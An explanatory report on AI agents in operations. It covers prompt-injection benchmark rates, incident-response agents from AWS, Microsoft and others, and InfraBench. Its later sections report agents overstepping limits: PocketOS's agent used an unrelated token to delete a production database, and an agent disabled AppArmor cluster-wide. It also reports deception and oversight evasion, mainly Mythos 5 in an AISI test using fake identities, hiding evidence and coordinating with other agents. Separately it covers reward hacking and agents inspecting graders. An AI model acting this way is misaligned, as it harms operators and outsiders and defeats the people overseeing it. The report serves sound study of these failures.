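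Anthropic later tested its models on a benchmark it had developed with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and with Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and 0.5% of the time against the older Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 5.5%. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on this benchmark, ahead of Opus 5.

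If every attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, about 3% of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts. The actual figure was 2.0%, which suggests that some attacks work repeatedly while most rarely or never do. An attacker who finds one that works can reuse it on other projects with a similar agent. Even an attack that worked 0.2% of the time would succeed on about 20 of 10,000 projects if tried once on each.

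An agent's resistance to attack also varies with its task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The perfect score in coding may be partly due to the test. Digital Applied (2026) cites a later evaluation of coding agents against *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. These attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's newer Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

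According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which come from the user, and 97.13% of indirect ones. The companies' tests differ too much to rank the models by comparing Sol's 2.87% failure rate on indirect injections with Opus 5's 2.0%. VentureBeat noted in June that Anthropic published results from an outside benchmark, while OpenAI used an internal one.

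High scores can also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the usual tests, so it trained another model to find new attacks. In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, a security company, has a commercial interest in finding failures, but even one working attack shows that a model is not immune.

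## Agents on call for live services, December 2025 to December 2026

Companies that run live services keep an engineer *on call* to respond at any hour when one fails. By 2026, agents were doing parts of this job. Most of the job is reading, so an agent can do much of it with read-only credentials. Most of the danger comes at the end, when someone chooses a repair and applies it to a system that customers are using.

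### What an on-call engineer does

Suppose the online shop's checkout starts failing at two in the morning. A monitoring program notices that too many orders are ending in errors, opens a ticket and *pages* the engineer, which means sending an alert meant to wake them. The engineer then works through roughly these steps:

1. Triage the alarm: decide whether it is real, what caused it and who is affected.
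2. Query the evidence. *Metrics* are measurements such as errors per minute, *logs* are the messages a program writes as it runs, and *traces* follow one request through several services. The engineer also looks at recent releases and settings changes.
3. Rank the possible causes and look for evidence that rules some of them out.
4. Get the service working again, for example by restarting a server, adding capacity or going back to the previous release.
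5. Repair the underlying fault, usually through a pull request, and close the incident.

Steps 4 and 5 are different jobs. If a program slowly uses up its server's memory, a restart may bring the checkout back within a minute, but the checkout will fail again in a few days unless someone fixes the program.

Agents have made the most progress on the first three steps. Stevens (2026) reported in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that agents help smaller teams find root causes and patch faster. *Incident command* is the job of coordinating the response, including deciding what to try next. In most of the systems described below, a person still makes that decision.

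An agent that only reads data is still exposed to indirect prompt injection, since a web server's logs may contain whatever a visitor typed into the search box. Read-only credentials limit what a hijacked agent can do, but such an agent could still post a false diagnosis that a tired engineer acts on.

### What the AWS and Microsoft agents may change

AWS DevOps Agent investigates incidents and recommends fixes, which a person or another program then has to carry out. For example, AWS says that if a database is rejecting writes because the team has reserved too little capacity, the agent may recommend reserving more. If a program responds slowly because AWS has to start a new copy for each burst of traffic, the agent may recommend keeping more copies ready.

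AWS shows on its developer blog how to connect DevOps Agent to Kiro CLI, the terminal version of Kiro. An alarm starts the investigation, and DevOps Agent writes a plan. The plan triggers Kiro CLI on AWS's build service, where Kiro edits the code and opens a pull request. After a person approves the pull request, a step AWS calls "the only human touchpoint", the pipeline releases the change.

In that design, the fix can't reach production without approval, but approving the code also starts the release. The reviewer therefore has to judge the diagnosis as well as the code. A well-written change that doubles the database's capacity is useless if the real problem is a faulty query. The damage Kiro could do before the review depends on the credentials it finds on the build machine. An attacker got the token for Amazon Q's code from a build machine. AWS has since launched Greenlight, a rule-checking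 service (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*).

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for *site reliability engineering*, the work of keeping live services running) can apply repairs itself. According to Microsoft's *execute mitigations*, the agent diagnoses the problem, chooses an action, checks its permissions, carries out or proposes the action, and verifies that it worked. It logs who started the action, what changed, why, and whether it succeeded.

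Microsoft's *run modes* describes two levels of independence. In Review mode, the agent proposes a repair and a person decides whether to approve it. In Autonomous mode, the agent can make any repair that its permissions allow without approval, such as restarting a service or adding capacity. A global setting caps the mode that any individual task can use. As of March 2026 the default cap was Review, so under default settings the agent could not make any repair without approval.

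Microsoft's guidance contradicts itself about this cap. Its table allows only Review when the global setting is Review, but according to the text below the table, most teams leave the global setting at Review and switch selected tasks to Autonomous. A team that relies on the cap should test it.

Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for daily health checks, cost reports and incidents in staging. This is sensible if staging is separate from production, which the test database at Replit was not.

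Microsoft has also rebuilt the agent so that its limits don't depend on the model following instructions. The agent receives authority for one task at a time, which expires when the task ends, and forbidden actions fail. Such a limit could have denied Kiro permission to delete the environment in the Cost Explorer outage, but only if whoever defined the task had thought to exclude deletion.

### The Kiro team's triage agent

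The team that serves AI models to Kiro's users has put its own agent on call. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the agent works. The account is unusually specific, though it is also an advertisement, since Amazon sells Kiro and the agent runs on the same Kiro CLI that customers use.

A program watches the ticket queues and starts a separate Kiro session for each ticket. The session connects through MCP servers to logs, tickets, pipelines, code review, chat and AWS accounts. Its instructions include an index of 107 *skills*, each a written playbook for one situation, and the agent opens one only when a ticket matches. The team found that putting every playbook in the prompt stopped working at about ten playbooks, because the model's context window filled with instructions for alarms that had not gone off.

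The strongest available model leads the investigation, and cheaper models carry out parts of it. For ambiguous judgments, the system queries models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ.

In the main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's replies were stalling partway through. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence and a recommended next step. It concluded that customers were affected and the cause was either a production bug or a change in capacity. The on-call engineer then had to decide whether to escalate the problem or address the bug.

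Thirteen minutes is fast, and a person might have needed much of that time just to wake up and log in. But the agent had only narrowed the cause to two possibilities, and Somarouthu calls the diagnosis "defensible", which is a weaker claim than "correct". The 13 minutes also don't include the time customers had to wait for someone to fix the problem after the diagnosis.

A second example better shows what an agent can add. An alarm on another new model seemed to indicate a service-wide capacity shortage. The agent matched each error to a record of where the request had gone. It traced 96.5% of the errors to two isolated groups of servers and found none in the others. This ruled out a general shortage and led to a hidden bug in software the service depended on. An engineer could have matched the records too, but probably not across dozens of accounts in the middle of a weekend night.

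Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. This makes the job much safer than it sounds, but the percentage doesn't measure how much harm the remaining calls could do. At that rate, an investigation with 200 calls would include about six that write something. Most of those might be comments on a ticket, but a single write to a pipeline could do more harm than all the reads together.

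The team therefore limits what the agent can do. Its AWS credentials are read-only, so it can't use them to restart or delete anything. An engineer decides how to respond to each incident. The agent can draft a new playbook after an unfamiliar incident, but engineers review it.

Other parts of the system spread mistakes more easily. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session, so a single correction can prevent or cause hundreds of errors, depending on whether it is right. The team has already had trouble with this, when its system for capturing lessons accepted whatever text was pending. Running many agents at once also required coordination. If ten of them notice the same fault, a shared record ensures that only one reports it to the team responsible.

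### From an alert to a pull request

LaunchDarkly sells software for switching features on and off in live systems, and it markets the same platform for controlling agents and for systems that repair themselves. Its *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) describes how an internal team automated the step after triage with three Cursor agents, which pass work to each other through the ticket system Jira.

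1. The triage agent reads an alert about a live service or a failed pipeline, examines the logs and recent releases, and posts a summary. If it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real and that someone can act on it, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket.
2. The validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and pass the problem to a person.
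3. The implementation agent makes the change, opens a pull request and asks the engineer on call to review it.

Separating the validator from the triage agent makes it harder for one bad guess to lead to a code change. The separation helps most if the validator rechecks the logs instead of judging only whether the plan sounds reasonable. As with two AI code reviews, the second check adds little if both agents make the same mistake.

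A pull request works well for an alarm about a nightly job that keeps failing, because nothing gets much worse while the engineer reads the code. But if the shop's checkout is down, the engineer can't wait for a new version to go through review and tests, and will usually first restart a server or return to the previous release.

Some repairs change data rather than code. If a bug has marked a customer's order as cancelled, someone has to correct that record in the live database. LegalZoom, an online legal services company, lets an agent propose such changes and a person approve them. In the stricter version of its process, the approver can't be the person who proposed the change. The system then reads the record again just before writing to it, and rejects the change if the record no longer matches what the agent saw. Without this check, an engineer might approve a correction after a colleague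 has already refunded the order.

These systems differ mainly in what has to happen before production changes:

| System | What it delivers | What happens before production changes |
|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent with Kiro CLI | A pull request | A person approves it, which also starts the release |
| Azure SRE Agent in Review mode | A proposed action | A person approves the action |
| Azure SRE Agent in Autonomous mode | A completed action | The agent checks its own permissions |
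| The Kiro team's triage agent | A diagnosis and a recommendation | An engineer decides what to do |
| LaunchDarkly's three agents | A pull request | A second agent approves the plan, then the on-call engineer reviews the code |

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, uses Claude on incidents in the company's own services. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference, Palcuie (2026) described Claude's ability to observe logs and traces as superhuman. But he said it still struggles to tell causes from correlations, and that automated systems can't yet replace human judgment. He also discussed how to use AI on call without letting engineers lose their expertise. His employer sells Claude, so he has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

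The two findings fit together. Many measurements change at once during an outage, so a program that can read them all will find many correlations. Suppose the shop released a new version and began a sale at 2:00, and checkout errors started at 2:03. If the sale brought in more customers than the database could handle, going back to the old version wouldn't help. The engineer might still try that first, because bad releases cause many outages. That would waste time, and the engineer might then restart the database while it was still overloaded.

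More logs from the same three minutes may not show whether the release caused the failure, but comparing servers can. If servers still running the old version are failing too, the release is probably not the cause. The Kiro team's agent made this kind of comparison when it found that only two groups of servers had errors, so an agent can reason well about causes when the records already contain such a contrast.

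Other cases need an experiment to confirm the cause. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes getting a message at ten in the evening that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. He asked Claude, which found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. Previously, he would have expected to spend an hour on the problem. The timing made the feature a likely cause, and turning it off in a test pipeline would be an easy way to check. Engineers should not test a theory this way on a live payment system if a wrong guess would cut off the remaining customers.

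### Should an agent respond first?

Boris Tane thinks agents should respond to alarms before people do, and is building a company called Polylane around this idea. In August 2026, he argued in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) that alarms are designed around scarce human attention. Companies set them to go off only for large problems because each one may wake somebody. If an agent can investigate almost for free, a company can run thousands of checks instead of dozens and catch a small slowdown before it becomes an outage. The agent would fix what it could and page a person only when stuck, with the evidence ready.

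Tane also wants most investigations to end in a pull request, since a chat summary leaves the engineer to write the fix. The same agent would review new pull requests before release. For example, it might check live traffic to see whether a migration would lock a table that customers are writing to. Such a review could have caught the shop's blocking index build.

Cheap checks can lead to unnecessary repairs, a drawback that Tane plays down. Suppose the shop now gets 1,000 alarms a day and only ten are real. An agent that judges 99% of both real and false alarms correctly would respond to about ten real problems and about ten imaginary ones, so half of its repairs would be unnecessary. The engineers waste some time if each repair is a pull request, but if the agent can act directly, it makes about ten needless changes to the live system every day.

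Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex systems, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He agrees that agents will resolve many incidents. He compares an agent on call to an automatic control system, like the software that helps fly an aircraft. Such a system has to be complex to handle many situations, but that complexity makes it hard for people to understand when something goes wrong. He cites the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases where complex automation behaved in ways people did not expect.

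Hochstein worries that agents will try to fix an incident they can't handle and make it worse. An engineer would then have to work out both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while they were still making changes. Hochstein also expects more capable models to be harder to predict.

Microsoft advertises Azure SRE Agent's ability to choose its response based on the evidence. A script does the same thing every time, while the agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart on Monday and extra capacity on Tuesday. That flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that an engineer who joins an incident late can't assume what the agent has done and has to read its log.

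The disagreement is about whether an agent can tell when it is stuck. Tane's plan requires that it can, because an agent that wrongly concludes it has fixed the problem has no reason to page anyone. Hochstein assumes that agents sometimes can't tell. An engineer may also fail to recognise a hopeless approach, but usually works more slowly and can explain the approach to colleagues.

A company can also limit the damage without settling this question. It could allow an agent one or two repair attempts per incident, block further changes by the agent once a person takes over, and page someone if the service has not recovered within a fixed time. The monitoring program can apply the last rule by itself, so someone is paged even when the agent is confident.

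Tane suggests a two-week trial in which a team picks its noisiest alarm, gives an agent read access, and has it post its findings before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often the engineers found something the agent had missed. This trial is safe and takes little effort, but it is likely to overstate the agent's ability. Most noisy alarms don't indicate a real problem, so an agent that always answered "false alarm" would do well, and engineers who have read the agent's answer are more likely to agree with it. A harder trial would replay old, serious incidents and hide the agent's answer until the engineers had written down their own.

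### How researchers test infrastructure agents

Several research groups have built tests in which an agent has to operate software and not only write it. AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, test agents on running cloud services and on IT automation more widely. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, compare their own test with two newer ones:

| Test | What the agent does | What counts as success |
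|---|---|---|
| DevOps-Gym | Builds and configures software, monitors it, fixes issues and writes tests | The build, monitoring, fix and test objectives for the project |
| SREGym | Diagnoses and ends failures in live services on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers | Automatic checks of the diagnosis and the fix |
| InfraBench | Repairs or sets up servers, storage and databases | Checks that the system works, that the repair lasts and that the agent has cleaned up |

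InfraBench currently has 12 tasks, including restoring power to a physical server by remote control, setting up a storage cluster, removing a crashed database server from a group, and recovering lost data. Each agent works without help and gets full administrator rights, the same interfaces a human operator would use, and typically 30 minutes. When the time is up, a hidden grading program examines the system. Depending on the task, it may restart the service to check whether the repair survives.

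In the October 2026 version, Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, with three attempts at each task. The average score gives partial credit, while the last column counts only attempts that passed every scored check.

| Model | Agent program | Average score | Perfect attempts, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 89.2% | 28 (77.8%) |
| Grok 4.5 | Cursor CLI | 84.3% | 27 (75.0%) |
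| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 83.1% | 26 (72.2%) |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Qoder CLI | 81.4% | 25 (69.4%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini CLI | 75.5% | 24 (66.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 52.6% | 13 (36.1%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenCode | 45.5% | 13 (36.1%) |

Twelve tasks are too few to rank the top agents, whose scores are close. The gap between Fable 5 and Sonnet 4.6 is more meaningful because both ran in Claude Code. Gao and colleagues didn't test any OpenAI models or Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, so the best current agents may do better.

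For an on-call team, the share of perfect attempts is a better guide than the average score. Even the best combination left something undone in more than one attempt in five. Fable 5 completed 10 of the 12 tasks in at least one of three attempts, but InfraBench rebuilds the system before each attempt, which nobody can do with a live service. In production, the second attempt starts from whatever the first one left behind, as in the incident Hochstein predicts.

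Higher spending did not bring higher reliability. The 36 attempts cost about $58 with Fable 5, or $1.61 each, and about $15 with Grok 4.5. They cost $194 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was less reliable than either. One agent took 1,630 steps on a single attempt and sent the model about 60 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that models process. An agent that keeps trying may be making no progress, which is another argument for limiting attempts.

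Agents did best at getting systems to work. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked immediately, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure is not a general rate.

InfraBench also provides little evidence about AWS DevOps Agent or Azure SRE Agent specifically. None of its tasks use a commercial provider's managed services, where an agent would have to deal with that provider's networks and permissions. Gao and colleagues plan to add some and expand the test to between 40 and 60 tasks.

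### One task, step by step

One of the two tasks with cleanup checks comes from a real incident at a university computing centre. The centre used Pelican, software that lets research institutions share large collections of data. An *origin* is a server that provides the data, and a central registry keeps a record that other servers use to confirm the origin's identity. When staff rebuilt an origin, it got a new identity but the registry still had the old one, so users could no longer get their data.

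A full repair has several parts:

1. The agent finds that the origin's current key doesn't match the one in the registry.
2. It corrects the registry's record so that other servers trust the origin again.
3. It restores the services that depend on this trust, which store copies of the data and direct requests to the right server.
4. It confirms that a user can retrieve a file.
5. It closes the incident, which includes removing a marker that says one is open.

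The grader makes 15 checks. Some agents failed at the first step because they took the origin's "approved" listing in the registry as proof that the trust record was fine, and never compared the keys. Others corrected the keys but cut off another server, so users still couldn't get their files. The strongest failed attempts passed 14 checks but left the marker in place. Only one of the 54 attempts, by Grok 4.5, closed the incident completely.

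That last omission has a large effect on the score because InfraBench gives more weight to checks that fewer attempts pass. Each check's weight is (1 − *p*) + 0.1, where *p* is the share of attempts that passed it, so a check that everyone passes has a weight of 0.1 and one that almost nobody passes has a weight close to 1.1. The check for the marker had a weight of about 1.08. Fable 5 averaged only 0.50 on this task, so omitting the marker apparently lost it about half the score.

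A leftover file or setting that marks an incident as open may lead colleagues to keep looking for a fault that no longer exists, or to hold back a release. Some agents may not have known that clearing the marker was part of the job. Gao and colleagues keep the grading rules hidden, and they chose some requirements because operators expect them without stating them. A new engineer might leave the marker in place too, though a colleague would probably point it out the first time.

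The agents that trusted the word "approved" are more relevant to the dispute between Tane and Hochstein. They stopped because they saw a sign of success, not because they had run out of ideas, and an agent in that position would not page a person. InfraBench gives agents nobody to ask, so it can't measure how often they ask for help when they should.

### Whether a harmful repair loses points

InfraBench penalises a repair that causes further damage if one of its checks detects the damage. An agent that breaks a network connection fails the checks that depend on that connection and can't start over. If it damages the system so badly that the grader can't run, it scores zero. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, InfraBench is the only test listed as collecting evidence about risky actions. Tests that check whether a service works again, such as SREGym, could still detect some damage indirectly.

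The penalty can be too small. In the Pelican task, an agent that corrects the keys but cuts off another server still gets credit for the keys. On a live system, the same actions might leave users no better off and create a second fault for the engineer to find.

Agents also did damage while investigating. In one task, the agent has to recover data from SQLite, a small database program. The missing data survives only in a file of recent changes, and opening the database can make SQLite delete that file. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt lost the file this way. A careful operator would have copied the files first. The Kiro team treats reading as safe, which is reasonable when AWS enforces read-only access, but an administrator's command that appears only to read data can still change it.

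Gao and colleagues also had a language model review logs from 515 attempts for dangerous commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the grading system, and one combination downloaded the published solution twice, so a few scores may be too high. Three other commands deleted data or wiped a server, and two switched off a security feature. The review was incomplete, so the true number of dangerous commands could be higher.

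These flags do not affect the score. The two cases involving the security feature came from a task to set up a storage cluster. AppArmor, which limits what each program on a Linux machine can access, was blocking one step. Changing the rule responsible would have been the narrow solution, but in one attempt each, Claude Opus 4.8 and Cursor's Composer 2.5 disabled AppArmor's protection broadly across a seven-machine cluster. Opus 4.8 was the only model with a perfect average on this task, so its attempt that disabled the protection must have received full marks.

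## Agents that worked around a restriction, April to October 2026

The agents at Replit and Amazon damaged live systems with permissions they already had. In several cases from 2026, an agent instead ran into a restriction and looked for another way to finish its task. Checking an agent's permissions is less effective at preventing this kind of failure, because the agent may find a credential or route that nobody meant to give it.

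### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes management software for rental businesses and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 25 April 2026 PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reported on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor's and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage attached to a service. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single call to Railway's interface deleted the volume, which held the production data.

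Someone had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. But nothing limited it to that job or to staging, so it could also delete production storage. PocketOS hadn't realised this, according to *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway also kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the same call deleted them too.

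The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (27 April 2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

The deletion would have been prevented if the token had worked only for domains, or if the agent had stopped at the mismatch and reported it. The case differs from the Kiro outage, where the agent inherited an engineer's overly broad role. PocketOS could have reviewed every permission it deliberately gave its agent and still have missed the token, which was in an unrelated file.

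The agent may not have treated the mismatch as a restriction. A failed credential can be a fault, like a missing file, and agents are useful partly because they repair faults without asking. A failed credential can also mean that its holder isn't supposed to have access. Only the second case is a reason to stop, but the error message may look the same in both.

### The written confession

Crane's post was titled "An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing." The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, for much the same reason that the Replit agent's claim of panic was weak evidence.

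The model wrote its answer afterwards, from a session that shows which commands ran but may not show why the model chose them. If the session contains rules that the agent broke and a message from an angry user, the model is likely to answer with an apology that lists those rules. It could write that apology whether it had weighed the rules and ignored them, misread the situation, or never considered them.

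The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five advanced models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Any reasoning the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence of its motive, though even that may be incomplete. It would be better still to put the model back in the same situation with one fact changed and see whether it acts differently. AISI later ran this kind of experiment on a more serious case.

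### What Claude did on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken during tests and the company's own use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
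- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the sensitive forms included a police tip that Claude had invented.

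Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. That is a fair description of the outcomes, but the harm a workaround does depends on what the restriction protects. An agent that gets past a token requirement to read a web page may be doing the same thing as the PocketOS agent, with less at stake.

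A list of cases doesn't show how often agents work around restrictions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. For a company deciding how much to rely on its restrictions, a more useful figure is the share of restrictions an agent works around when it meets them. That share is higher, because most responses never run into a restriction. If an agent met one in every thousand responses, for example, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that it worked around one restriction in ten.

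The same notes report a harsher test in which Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS used, acted destructively in 40% to 48% of coding sessions, compared with 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview. The testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, so these rates don't predict how often either model would act destructively in ordinary work. But the results suggest that Mythos Preview, the newer model, was less likely to continue destructive actions already begun in the text it was given.

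Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already built a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The internet cutoff and the monitoring program both restrict what Claude can do without requiring Claude to behave differently.

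### The UK cyber test, July 2026

AISI's more serious case began as a routine test of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network, an exercise known as *capture the flag*. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The public can't use the models without these filters.

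On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

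In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that the real target might install). It submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and some later agents found them and reused its accounts.

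The attack had to go through a pull request, and the maintainer rejected the code in ordinary review even though the agent was trying to deceive them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still targeted real people.

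Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In September, it had been more reassuring about four earlier incidents in its own cyber tests. It said that Claude had never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The UK AISI incident involved both concealment and an attempt at coordination. Anthropic may still be right that conduct this extreme is unlikely in ordinary use, but the PocketOS agent was doing ordinary work when it used a token nobody had given it for the task.

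### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas". If it had sincerely and reasonably believed this, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

During long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary so that the model doesn't exceed its context window. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, while another program generated fake results for its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. They also asked the model directly whether an attack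 would hurt anyone.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

In the last result, a blunt instruction in the summary stopped 22 of 25 attacks that the facts alone had not stopped. A company shouldn't rely on such an instruction, because the other three attacks still succeeded. A rule in the user's request might have worked better.

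Safety tests that consist of questions can miss the gap between a model's answers and its actions, because a model can answer correctly and still do something else fifty steps into a difficult task. Most of the other models in the comparison showed the same gap, although for some it nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches whichever conclusion lets it continue the task, regardless of the evidence. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was a planted AI because the project contained a `CLAUDE.md` file. But many human programmers keep such a file, and Robbes and colleagues counted it as a sign that a project uses a coding agent. Mythos 5 also argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise.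 Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

They suggest that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that made finishing seem acceptable. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training process. If it is right, reading an agent's reasoning gives less protection than it seems to. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

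The researchers then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave in the runs where it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
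| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but Opus 5.5 usually rejected the attack as wrong, while GPT-5.5 usually found it too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore carry it out. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of room in about three quarters of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

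Anthropic's models behaved much better in tests between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's researchers say they can't separate the two effects. The question matters to companies that use these models, because an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave worse in production.

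### How often agents cheat

More teams will see an agent take a forbidden shortcut than see one attack a stranger. In such *reward hacking*, an agent passes the check on a task without properly doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated this way, averaged over 25 scenarios, in figures published in December 2026.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та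 Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model, and the deleted build file resembles what could go wrong in a real pipeline. But the rates don't estimate how often an agent will damage production, because a test of cheating has to offer a way to cheat and many real tasks don't. The average also combines acts with very different consequences, such as faking a test result and deleting another team's file.

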